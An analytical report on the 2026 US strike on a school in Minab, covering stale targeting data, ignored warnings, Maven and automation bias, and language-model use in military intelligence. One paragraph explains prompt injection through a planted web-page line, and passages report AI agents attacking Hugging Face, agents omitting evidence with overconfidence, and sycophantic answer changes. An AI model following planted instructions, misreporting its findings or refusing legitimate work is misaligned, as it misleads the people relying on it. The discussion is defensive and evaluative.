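| 2013 | The base and the future school share one compound | Satellite images |
| 2013–2016 | A wall goes up between them, and the school gets its own entrances | Satellite images |
| 2017–2018 | A play area, bright walls and a football pitch are visible from space | Commercial satellite images |
| 2019 | A US analyst notes the changes in a tool with no link to the target database | Press reports, unnamed officials |
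| 2020 | The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, warns of long-standing faults in the database | Los Angeles Times |
| December 2025 | People appear to be playing in the school yard | Satellite images, reported by CNN |
| Early 2026 | Databases warn that Iranian entries are out of date, and commanders go ahead | Three unnamed sources |
| 28 February 2026 | A Tomahawk hits the school | Satellite images, missile fragments, preliminary inquiry |

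An entry of this kind can be correct when an analyst writes it and become wrong while nobody is looking at it. Suppose that each year one military building in 1,000 becomes a school, a clinic or some other civilian site. The chance that an entry is wrong in this way after t years is

1 − 0.999^t,

which is 0.1% after one year and about 1% after ten. A list of 1,000 targets that analysts had checked within the past year would then include at most about one such building. If all the entries were ten years old, it would include about ten. The rate is invented, but the example shows why even a small rate of change becomes dangerous on a long, old list.

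A US official told AP that an analyst had identified the building in Minab as a school as early as seven years before the strike, but that the discovery did not spread far enough among the military's staffs and agencies. The people who developed targets did not know about it. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one. Anyone who looked only at the target entry would therefore have missed the analyst's correct identification.

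Analysts also reviewed the building several times without updating the entry. The New York Times, as cited by The Decoder, reported that the images they used were seven years old, while CNN's sources said that some targets relied on intelligence from a decade earlier. If the images dated from 2019, they already showed the wall and the play area. In that case, their age does not fully explain the mistake, and somebody either failed to look closely or looked without asking whether the building was still military.

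It is also unclear what the entry said. One person told The Washington Post that it described a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The New York Times reports only that the DIA's coding labelled the building a military target. According to another unnamed source, either the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff was probably responsible for updating the entry. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which had concentrated on Iranian missiles and countries such as China.

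The US had made a similar mistake in 1999, when it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and that it had suffered because his staff were spread too thin.

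### The warnings and the rush for targets

CNN reported on 7 July that senior commanders had bypassed warnings about the age of the data. Three unnamed sources told CNN that the commanders had received messages that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*, 2026). The alerts were part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

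The Chinese state news agency Xinhua gives more of CNN's account in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). Users of both MIDB and MARS were told to update information about Iranian targets before using it. Pentagon leaders were pressing junior officers for targets in the last days before the war and in the weeks after it began. Short of time, analysts first updated the "high-level" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which could move and posed the most immediate threat to American forces. Many "low-level" targets, including the school, still had old entries when the war started.

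It was reasonable to check the most dangerous targets first, but if CNN's account is correct, it was a mistake to strike the others before anyone had checked them. Unlike a mobile launcher, a building doesn't move, so waiting a day for a recent satellite picture would usually do little harm. Commanders may have wanted to hit the Guard's navy before it could threaten shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which Trump had made a priority. That would be a stronger reason to strike boats and weapons quickly than to strike an unchecked building.

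The warnings may have been easy to ignore. As CNN describes them, they covered Iranian targets in general and did not single out the school. An officer who sees the same message on nearly every entry learns that the list contains errors but not where they are. A more useful warning would have included the date of the last image, the date someone last confirmed the building's use, and any conflicting reports from other tools.

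The difference between a general and a specific warning also matters legally. The laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Just Security argues that relying on information that is years out of date is hard to reconcile with that duty when the site is fixed and recent images are freely available. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) likewise considers the use of old intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions.

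A war crime is harder to prove, because it generally requires intent. Just Security wrote before CNN's report that commanders were unlikely to be criminally responsible for failing to keep data current unless someone had specifically warned them of the misclassification. The warnings that CNN later described were about old data, not about a school. Just Security considered dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, since it requires only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it.

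### What machine learning had to do with it

Suspicion fell on AI within days, because the US military was using the Maven Smart System and the language model Claude in the campaign. Accounts of their role have since changed in emphasis.

In March, the inquiry examined whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake. Officials told The New York Times that this was unlikely and that the strike probably resulted from a common human error. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that the US had been compiling Iranian targets for decades, and that it would be surprising if this one had not already been on a list. In the commentary *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, dolos reached the same conclusion, and openly conjectured that planners had long ago copied the building from the database into a contingency plan for war with Iran, which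 then became a strike list.

This account is plausible but does not rule out every role for Maven. Two people familiar with the system told The Washington Post that it had suggested targets, supplied coordinates and ranked targets by importance during the planning. According to Klare, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, publicly described a narrower role in which Maven combined information about enemy positions and matched targets with units and weapons. If planners loaded the old entry into Maven, the system could have processed it like any other target. Just Security warned that software might in this way give an old mistake "a false aura of analytical confidence". It is not publicly known whether Maven ranked or suggested the school.

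Some people argued that more AI would have prevented the strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, drew on former officers and people familiar with the campaign, who said that analysts had missed subtle changes in satellite images that software comparing the images pixel by pixel might have found. The task suits machine learning because the exact location was known. The software would only have to detect a new wall, new entrances and a sports field there, whereas finding a hidden tank means searching a large area.

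A person has to start the comparison. According to Albergotti's sources, people review targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send a site for computer analysis if they notice something odd. But without comparing old and new pictures, they had little reason to find this site odd.

Running the comparison on every target would avoid this problem but produce many false alarms, because military sites change for all sorts of reasons. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 old sites show some visible change and that ten of those 500 have become civilian. Only 1 flag in 50 would then reveal a serious mistake. At ten minutes per flag, checking them all would take about 83 hours, or a little over eight hours for each of ten analysts. That seems feasible for a planned war. Much simpler checks might also have worked, since the school had its own website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

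In July, CNN's report moved attention from the analysts to the commanders. It did not blame AI, but it weakened the argument that better detection was the main thing missing. A person had detected the change in 2019, and the databases had contained warnings that their entries were old. A warning from another tool would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

In September, CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a report from China's state broadcaster, summarised an American news story about the unreleased inquiry. According to that story, investigators listed overreliance on AI, flawed intelligence and old images among the causes. Unnamed officials said that some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws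 in the intelligence.

These three accounts are compatible. Software need not have created the error for people to rely on it too much. If the September report is correct, some staff took the absence of a flag to mean that the data were sound, a form of automation bias. How reassuring a missing flag should be depends on whether the tool looks for the problem at all. Take the earlier example, in which 1% of old entries describe buildings that have become civilian. If a tool flags 90% of these and nothing else, the chance that an unflagged entry is wrong falls to

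0.01 × 0.1 / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.1%.

If the tool does not check for outdated entries, the chance remains 1%. The screen looks the same in both cases, much as "unknown" on USS Gettysburg looked the same whether or not the identification equipment was working.

Maven probably had little ability to find such errors in February, judging by the changes made to it since. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes, according to The Yeshiva World, which cites Bloomberg. The system can now reassess the underlying intelligence, flag inconsistencies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian.

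It is unclear from public accounts whether the warnings in MIDB and MARS also appeared in Maven. If they did, the staff who expected Maven to flag old data missed or ignored them. Otherwise, the military had copied target information into a new display without the warnings, the most important information about the target.

Palantir's answer may be right about the contract, but it does not make the arrangement safe. A supplier can reasonably say that it does not own the data, and a database agency can say that its entries carried a warning. Somebody still has to be responsible for the connection between the software and the database, and for telling users plainly what the software does not check.

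### Five checks that did not stop the strike

Assurance covers the whole path from a database entry to an approved strike. At least five safeguards along that path should have protected the school in Minab.

| Barrier | What it should have done | What reportedly happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the age of data | Forced a new look before anyone used an old entry | The entry went to Central Command with its military label | Unnamed officials |
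| Links between tools | Carried the 2019 note to the target database | The note stayed in a separate tool | Press reports, unnamed officials |
| Warnings | Kept unchecked targets off the strike list | Commanders went ahead for "expediency" | Unnamed sources |
| Pre-strike review | Compared the site with recent images and public information | Reviewers did not identify the school | Unnamed officials; details unknown |
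| Civilian-harm staff | Put the school on the list of protected sites | The list was out of date, and work on it had stopped | A named former official |

The pre-strike review is the least understood part of the strike. US doctrine requires current target data, and several groups check it. When the DIA's information is old, intelligence officers are expected to update it with images from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. Lawyers review the target, and a senior commander usually approves it.

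Target vetting, a further check of the underlying intelligence, is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether Central Command used it. Three people familiar with the process told The Washington Post that older targets may not have received fresh vetting, given the speed and scale of the campaign. Hundreds of new locations had also been added to the target list in the weeks before the war.

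A shortage of targeting specialists contributed to the problem. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the work. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

The civilian-harm staff might have provided a separate source of information. Congress ordered the creation of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence in 2022, and the Pentagon later cut most of its staff. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told AP that the cuts ended the office's work on "no-strike lists" of schools, hospitals and other protected places. But he said the list was already known to be out of date when he worked at the Pentagon. It is unclear whether the office would have reviewed Minab in time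 had it kept its staff.

The five barriers shared information, so they could all fail together. If they had failed independently and each had missed one error in ten, only 1 error in 100,000 would have passed all five. But as Just Security points out, a legal review that relied on the DIA's old label could not have revealed the mistake.

At least one check therefore has to start from the site instead of the database. An analyst could look at a recent image without seeing the military label and say what the building appears to be. For fixed targets, software could also block any entry over a certain age until a named officer confirms it or accepts the risk in writing. The officer could still go ahead in an emergency, but not just by ignoring a message, and investigators would know who made the decision.

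### Why good test scores would not have helped

A recognition model's test score measures only how often the model correctly identifies what is in the pictures it is given. Protecting a school also depends on who chooses the pictures, how old they are and what happens to the result.

A model that correctly recognises 99% of schools in satellite images would not help if nobody ran it on the building in Minab. If somebody gave it a picture from 2012, it might correctly report a military compound, but the answer would be 14 years out of date. If it received a recent picture and correctly reported a school, the finding might still end up in a tool that targeting staff do not use, as the analyst's note did in 2019.

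The chance that the whole system catches such an error is roughly a product:

P(error caught) = P(somebody checks the site with a recent image) × P(model recognises the school) × P(the finding stops the strike)

If staff check 10% of low-priority sites, the model recognises 90% of schools and every finding stops a strike, the system catches 9% of these errors. Raising the model's recognition rate to 99% increases this only to 9.9%, whereas checking twice as many sites with the original model doubles it to 18%. A developer who works only on the model would therefore see a much better test score but barely reduce the danger to children in such schools.

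If testers use the target database as their answer key, a model that wrongly labels the Minab school as military can be scored as correct. To catch this error, testers would need to confirm each building's current use from a separate source.

The revised Maven has a similar limit. The Yeshiva World reports that it cannot correct the official databases by itself. This restriction is sensible because automatic changes could introduce new mistakes or remove real targets. But a person must then examine every flag and change the official entry, or the old label will still be available to the next planner.

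An exercise with planted errors, like those suggested above for warship crews and Maven users, could measure how well the whole process catches mistakes if it included sites that have changed from military to civilian use. It would have to run at wartime speed, because a team that catches every error in a quiet week may miss many when leaders demand hundreds of targets.

### What the military did after the strike

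The US military normally carries out battle damage assessment, its review of a strike's results, in three stages. The first two establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, study all the available images and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign.

Analysts completed the first two stages of assessment within a week and concluded that the US was responsible, according to three unnamed sources quoted in Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. Nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, which the sources called unprecedented for a strike of such importance. One suggested that nobody had ordered it because of what happened in 2025, when a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes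 had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Another US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the formal investigation the Pentagon opened in March had replaced the third stage because the case needed a reviewer independent of the agencies that had helped prepare the strike. The DIA had supplied the old target label, so letting it review the case alone would have been a conflict of interest. One of the other sources replied that the investigation and the third stage could have gone ahead at the same time, with the DIA's analysis used as evidence rather than as a verdict on who was at fault.

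A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and interviewed people involved in the strike. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command then "locked down" their accounts so only a handful of officers could read them. The official who defended the process said the findings had reached Central Command in April, and that the command needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of mistakes.

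The most urgent lesson, that old entries for fixed sites were unsafe to use, could have been shared without naming a witness or assigning blame, even if there were good reasons to restrict witness statements while the inquiry was open. Central Command was still bombing Iran, and its planners could have used that information immediately. Some lessons eventually reached them. By September, in addition to the changes to Maven, the command had strengthened its rules for refreshing targets before a strike and added more public information about civilian activity. It is unclear when each change took effect or how many strikes preceded it.

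Most of the pressure to publish the investigation came from Congress. In June, senators tried to block Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed it over (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). About two dozen Democratic senators asked for at least an unclassified account. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information.

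In October, advisers to Hegseth told staff that the Pentagon would not release the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg, and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reports the plan. The Pentagon did not appear to have released the report by early December.

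Long delays are not unusual. The Navy took about a year to publish its investigation of USS Gettysburg. But less than a month after an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and explained what had happened. Central Command has held the Minab report since April, even though its own decisions are among those under investigation.

Without the report, outsiders cannot tell whether the changes to Maven address the main cause. A better display could help a great deal if staff never saw the warnings, but it will do much less if commanders saw them and went ahead anyway. The Pentagon also has not published any test of how many outdated entries the revised system finds.

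## Language models in intelligence analysis: Marines at sea and Maven users

For much of 2024 the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit, a US crisis-response force, sailed the Pacific aboard three ships and used generative AI for part of its intelligence work. The Marines used it to translate and summarise foreign media and to judge whether the coverage was friendly or hostile. The tools were built on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word and can therefore translate, summarise and answer questions. Errors in the prose these models produce are harder to notice and count than errors from a recognition model, which returns a label and a score that testers can mark right or wrong.

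### What the Marines reported

The unit's officers described the trial to reporters in February 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *Marines use generative AI tech during long deployment to the Pacific*. Major Victor Castro, a communications officer, said that staff used a model on classified and unclassified systems to summarise situation reports and other incoming information. Captain Kristin Enzenauer, a space operations officer, described a tool from the company Vannevar Labs that searched foreign media for all mentions of the unit and summarised them. She presented the results to commanders "probably biweekly", which can mean twice a week or every two weeks.

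Senior officers were enthusiastic. The unit's commander, Colonel Sean Dynan, called its use of AI "the tip of the iceberg". General Eric Smith, the head of the Marine Corps, said his only concern was the security of communications links, because young Marines were "completely comfortable" with generative AI. But people who are comfortable with a tool may not know when it is wrong. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft experiment, people with moderate experience of AI were the most likely to change their answers on its advice. The U.S. Marine Corps was also looking at agents by March 2026, when it held its *Generative & Agentic AI Workshop* (2026). Agents are language models that use other software to carry out tasks in several steps.

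DefenseScoop mentions no comparison of the summaries with the original articles, and no figures for missed articles, mistranslations, misjudged tone or time saved. A Marine can catch a false statement by opening the article behind a summary, but would have to read the whole article to notice that the summary left out a warning. To measure omissions, a linguist would have to read a random sample of the originals. As with the trials of ship detectors, finding no serious errors in about 60 articles would show only that the error rate is below 5%. Finding none in about 300 would show that it is below 1%.

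Tone needs a separate test because readers disagree about it. If two linguists agree on the tone of only 80% of articles, a model that agrees with either of them 80% of the time does about as well as a second linguist.

### What language models do in Maven

The Maven Smart System uses language models for a wider range of tasks. CSIS describes several of its tools, drawing partly on unpublished documents from Palantir. Maven Threads lets users ask questions about documents they upload. Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can access an organisation's own information and software, and Maven Logic lets people build functions around a language model without writing code. Another tool helps staff search the rules on what intelligence the US may share with each ally.

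Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told Manson that language models can also take in thousands of detections from recognition models and identify patterns over time. A user might ask whether more trucks than usual have visited a depot at night. A language model that works only from the list of detections cannot identify wrong labels. If the recognition model mistakes fuel trucks for missile launchers, the language model may describe a regular fuel delivery as a pattern of launcher movements.

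An unnamed official at the agency told Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The fivefold gain matches the daily target figures given earlier, but both come from Manson, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Accounts differ on how much the models influence the choice of targets. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* argues that Anthropic's Claude was an add-on, because Maven could already combine data and assess damage without it. On this view, Claude connected Maven's other parts and made them easier to use, but did not recommend targets. Batir describes a broader role that includes helping analysts interpret an enemy's intent and develop courses of action. Even a model that only retrieves information can affect a decision. If a user asks which air-defence sites near a port are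 active and the model searches the wrong dates, its answer can omit a site that sensors had detected.

### Answering from a manual: the Brazilian pilot study

A language model can answer from what it absorbed in training, but an analyst cannot trace such an answer to a source. A common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a set of trusted documents and gives the model the most relevant passages. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a system of this kind for Brazilian Air Force analysts, who use a technical manual to identify radars, antennas and command posts in reconnaissance images. It runs on a laptop without an internet connection, which would also suit a warship. It works in four steps:

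1. The software splits the manual into overlapping passages of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words). It also converts diagrams into written descriptions.
2. It turns each passage into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists.
3. When an analyst asks a question, it finds the 20 closest passages. A second model compares each one with the question and keeps the best five at most.
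4. The language model writes an answer from those passages and cites them.

In the pilot study, three small language models and four experienced analysts took the same ten-question multiple-choice test on radio waves and antennas. The analysts could consult the manual. Each model took the test twice, once justifying each answer in two to four lines and once giving only the letter of its choice. The study did not test whether the system could identify equipment in images.

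| | Correct out of 10 | Total time, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts (average of four) | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5, with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1, with justification | 5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |

Qwen's score of 8 in 7.1 minutes, which Dantas and colleagues emphasise, matched only the lowest-scoring of the four analysts. The other three answered every question correctly. That time was for the version without justifications, which gives an analyst nothing to check. With justifications, which the team considers essential for auditing, Qwen took longer than the fastest analyst, who needed 15 minutes. Better hardware would help, because the two larger models did not fit in the laptop's graphics memory.

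Llama got two more questions wrong when it had to justify its answers. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early error in a justification can lead the model to repeat it in the final answer. The difference could also be due to chance, since there were only ten questions and the team had changed the setting that controls how random the answers are. If the effect is real, it matters beyond this study, because asking a model to explain itself is a common safeguard.

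The analysts also wrote a report on a reconnaissance image without AI. They rated the task's mental demand at 6.0 out of 7 and its effort at 5.0. They have not yet repeated the task with the assistant, so the study shows that they found the work hard but not that the assistant makes it easier or more accurate.

### Errors that matter to an analyst

Language models sometimes invent facts. They generate words that fit the context, and a false detail can fit as well as a true one. If no document records where a tanker loaded its cargo, a model may name a plausible port. Dantas and colleagues cite a 2026 evaluation of AI for monitoring suspicious air traffic, which warned of overconfident errors and of interpretations that the evidence did not support. Citations help only if somebody reads the cited pages, because a real page may not support the model's claim.

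Leaving out evidence is at least as serious. In 2026 researchers from Redwood Research and METR, two organisations that study AI risks, investigated an incident in which hundreds of AI agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They used agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help them go through about 1,300 very long transcripts. As in intelligence analysis, they had to work out what had happened from more text than people could read. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), the GPT-5.6 Sol agents repeatedly omitted evidence, made errors and expressed too much confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol was a recent model, so these problems were not limited to old or small models.

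A summary can easily lose caveats because it has to be short. The analyst in the Baltic example judged, with moderate confidence, that the tanker was highly likely to be falsifying its position, but a summary might say that it "is falsifying its position". The loss grows when summaries are summarized again, as when situation reports go into a daily report and then a weekly one. If each of four steps keeps 90% of the caveats, only about 66% reach the commander.

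A model can also count one report as several, the error described in the section on Project Maven. Suppose 40 foreign articles say residents oppose the Marines' visit, and 36 of them reprint the same news agency story. There are at most five independent sources, but the model may write that dozens of outlets reported opposition. The Brazilian system removes passages that are identical except for spacing, but it would miss reworded or translated copies, which foreign media produce in large numbers.

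Language models can also err by agreeing with whatever the question assumes. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) describes long conversations with Microsoft Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo. Copilot at first answered confidently that language models would be useful for simulating opponents in wargames. After further questioning, it answered that they produce nonsense and struggle with complex scenarios. Johansson and Riihonen treat this as an admission, and the later answer was reasonable. But a model that tends to agree with its user might also have changed its answer if the first one had been right.

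This tendency makes answers to leading questions nearly worthless as evidence. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a ship is smuggling and asks a model why its route looks suspicious. If the model gives convincing reasons for 95% of smugglers and 80% of honest ships, a convincing answer should raise the analyst's estimate only to about 12%. The analyst would learn more by also asking for the best innocent explanation, or by giving the model several unlabelled routes and asking which one stands out.

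An opponent can cause the last error deliberately. A language model receives its user's instructions and the documents it reads as one stream of text, and it may follow an instruction hidden in a document, an attack called prompt injection. Anyone who expected the Marines to monitor local news could have put a line on a web page telling AI systems to describe the unit's reception as friendly. The danger is greater for an agent that can also change records or send messages. A navy can reduce the danger by cutting off the model that reads foreign text from other tools. It can measure the remaining risk by planting harmless instructions in test articles and counting how often the summaries follow them.

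### Judging the output by analysts' own standards

American intelligence agencies already judge human analysis by nine standards, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (2015). *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation* (Blasch, Sung and Nguyen, 2021) turns them into a scorecard that rates an AI system on each standard from 0 (poor) to 3 (excellent). The errors described above violate six of the nine standards.

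| Standard | What it asks for | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | The quality and credibility of the sources | One agency story presented as 36 reports |
| Uncertainty | How doubtful the main judgements are, and why | "Highly likely" shortened to "is" |
| Distinguishing | Evidence kept apart from assumptions and judgements | A guess about intent that reads like an observation |
| Alternatives | Other explanations and how likely they are | Only the explanation that the question suggested |
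| Consistency | Reasons why a judgement has or has not changed | A new answer without new evidence |
| Accuracy | Clear, precise and correct judgements | An invented port |

When Johansson and Riihonen repeated a conversation with Copilot on another day, it suggested different kinds of material to summarise, for no apparent reason. This inconsistency did no harm in a list of ideas, but a commander who received a different threat assessment from one day to the next would assume that the situation had changed.

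The remaining standards are relevance to the reader, logical argument and effective visuals. A fluent model may do well on these even when its facts are wrong, so adding up the scores would be misleading. A system that scored 3 on each of the other eight standards and 0 on accuracy would get 24 points out of 27, or 89%.

Blasch and colleagues give the example of a system that sorts documents into topics and summarises each one. It would score well on "distinguishing" if it showed how many reports each summary was based on and linked to them. It would score poorly on "alternatives" if it offered only one way to group the documents when the data were incomplete or noisy. The ratings in their example cases are illustrative, so they are not evidence that a high score predicts fewer errors. The scorecard is more useful as a list of features to ask for than as a measure of reliability.

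The British study by Hughes and colleagues looked at what happens when such output reaches people who are not analysts. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which assesses intelligence for the British government, commissioned it. Over seven months in 2023 and 2024, the team interviewed officials, held focus groups and ran an exercise in which senior officials reacted to AI-assisted intelligence in a simulated crisis.

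Hughes and colleagues concluded that refusing to use AI carries its own risk, because analysts who cannot read everything may miss an important pattern. They also found that AI adds to the uncertainty already in intelligence. Officials were more willing to trust AI to detect an event than to explain its cause, and more willing to trust it when a non-AI source agreed.

The study recommends standard wording for the limits of AI-assisted intelligence, and guidance on when to tell readers that AI contributed to an assessment. It also recommends keeping final assessments readable for people without technical training and making performance figures available on request. Officials should be able to get a short expert briefing before making a high-stakes decision that depends on AI. Hughes and colleagues also want a formal accreditation programme, in which each organisation tests a system for its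 own uses.

Language models make two of the officials' preferences harder to follow. A sentence such as "the port closed because of protests" reports an event and a cause together, so a reader cannot easily trust one and doubt the other. Sources that do not involve AI are also becoming rarer. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a US official who refuses to look at any work that staff have not run through AI at least once. Two reports that have passed through the same model may share its mistakes, so analysts would need a record of where a model translated, summarised or rewrote each source.

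### The change of supplier in 2026

Claude was the first leading language model on the Pentagon's classified networks, and Maven's language tools depended on it until a contract dispute in early 2026. Anthropic insisted on terms barring the use of Claude for fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon replied that defence software must be available for all lawful purposes, without restrictions from its supplier.

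In March the Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). It used two legal designations (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). A federal judge in San Francisco found one of them unlawful in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September. Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, Morse still expected the full court to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

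Meanwhile, the Pentagon went ahead with the replacement. Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026) reports that in June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that Maven had switched "months ago" and that about 90% of the overall move was complete. By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to a BBC report carried in Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026).

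Michael told reporters that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok "way faster" than both. He gave no accuracy figures, and popularity and speed are poor substitutes for them. Users may prefer a model because its answers match their own views, and a faster model produces more text for somebody to check. The Pentagon may have better evidence that it has not published.

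Michael also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model, whoever made it. A supplier can withdraw, fall behind its competitors or lose its contract. An organisation that has tested only one model must then use an untested replacement or work without a model.

### What to test again after a replacement

When a new language model goes into a system like Maven, the map, the data feeds and the access rules can stay the same, and most of the evidence that they work remains valid. But anything that depends on the model's answers needs new evidence. In a small example from the Brazilian study, asking for a justification left the scores of Qwen and DeepSeek unchanged, while Llama's was two points lower. Instructions that engineers refined for one model may therefore work poorly with another.

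| What to test | What may have changed | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and saved corrections | Rules written to fix the old model's habits may cause new errors | Run old and new models on the same questions, with and without the rules |
| Use of documents | The new model may overlook passages or answer when they contain no answer | Include questions that the documents cannot answer |
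| Words for uncertainty | "Likely" may stand for a different frequency | Compare past judgements with what happened |
| Resistance to planted instructions | An attack that failed before may now work | Hide harmless instructions in test documents |
| Agents and tools | The new model may search the wrong database or misuse a command | Run the agent on a copy of the system |
| Refusals | The new model may decline legitimate work or accept requests it should decline | Submit both kinds of request |
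| Users' habits | People may still check only where the old model used to fail | Plant errors and count how many users catch |

When a Brazilian analyst gives an answer a thumbs-down and adds a comment, the software can turn the comment into a rule for later answers. Up to 15 of these rules apply at once, and they are easy to overlook. One tester asked for target descriptions in numbered lists, which would probably do no harm if the model were replaced. But a rule telling an overcautious model to be more definite could make its replacement overconfident.

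Testers also need to compare the two models question by question, because models with similar total scores can make very different mistakes. Suppose the old model answered 450 of 500 test questions correctly and the new one answers 455. The new model might have corrected 35 of the old errors and made 30 new ones. Two-thirds of its 45 mistakes would then be on questions the old model got right, where experienced users have stopped checking.

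Words for uncertainty need the same care when a model is replaced. If the old model used "likely" for claims that turned out true 70% of the time, its usage was within the British range of 55 to 75% for that word. If the new model uses "likely" for claims that are true 45% of the time, the same word in a report will stand for a lower probability.

Having several models available reduces dependence on one supplier but multiplies the testing. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's general AI portal has offered ChatGPT and Grok alongside Google's Gemini since 31 August. Three models used for five kinds of task make 15 combinations. If each supplier updated its model every two months, these would need 90 rounds of tests a year, so most of the testing would have to be automated. Recognition models also need retesting after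 an update, but their results are easier to score.

An analyst could also check models against one another, much as Rowe suggested for ship classifiers, by giving two of them the same documents and looking closely wherever their answers differ. However, an instruction planted in the documents may mislead both models.

The March order set the date of the change before anyone could know how well the replacements would perform. If a new model had failed its tests as the deadline approached, Maven's users would have had to accept it, get an extension or do the work by hand. A unit that depends on a language model therefore needs to practise without one, and to measure how much of its foreign media its own linguists can read in a day.

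## Retraining and testing recognition models aboard warships

Maven's users changed language models in 2026 because the Pentagon ordered it. The US Navy wants to change the recognition models on its ships and aircraft routinely, and in a sonar trial that July, operators produced each new version in under five minutes. Frequent updates help a model adapt to new waters and targets, but each update also replaces a tested model with an untested one.

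### What the Navy is taking to sea

The Data Edge Collection Kit (DECK) gathers training data by automating a job that sailors did by hand in 2007. When a ship of interest passed an American carrier, sailors photographed it from the bridge wing with long lenses, and somebody later uploaded the pictures to a database, according to *GenAI at Sea for Naval Surface Forces* (Fox, 2026). Fox is a Navy commander and the strategy chief of Task Force Hopper, a small group that brings AI to surface ships. DECK's cameras feed recognition hardware on board, which picks out the items of interest so that the ship doesn't have to send terabytes of video over a satellite link. One aim is to train the software of uncrewed vessels with images that crewed ships collect.

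Applied Intuition delivered the first kit in March 2026. Its head of defence, Jason Brown, called the programme "relatively nascent" in DefenseScoop's *Navy program turns ships into continuous data pipelines for AI development* (2026). Accounts differ on how the loop works. Navy Secretary John Phelan said that DECK turns ships into "learning systems", and FedTech's *WEST 2026* (2026) describes models being retrained "on the fly" with ships' data. Applied Intuition (2026) describes a slower process, in which data is selected and models are retrained off the ship, and new versions arrive by radio.

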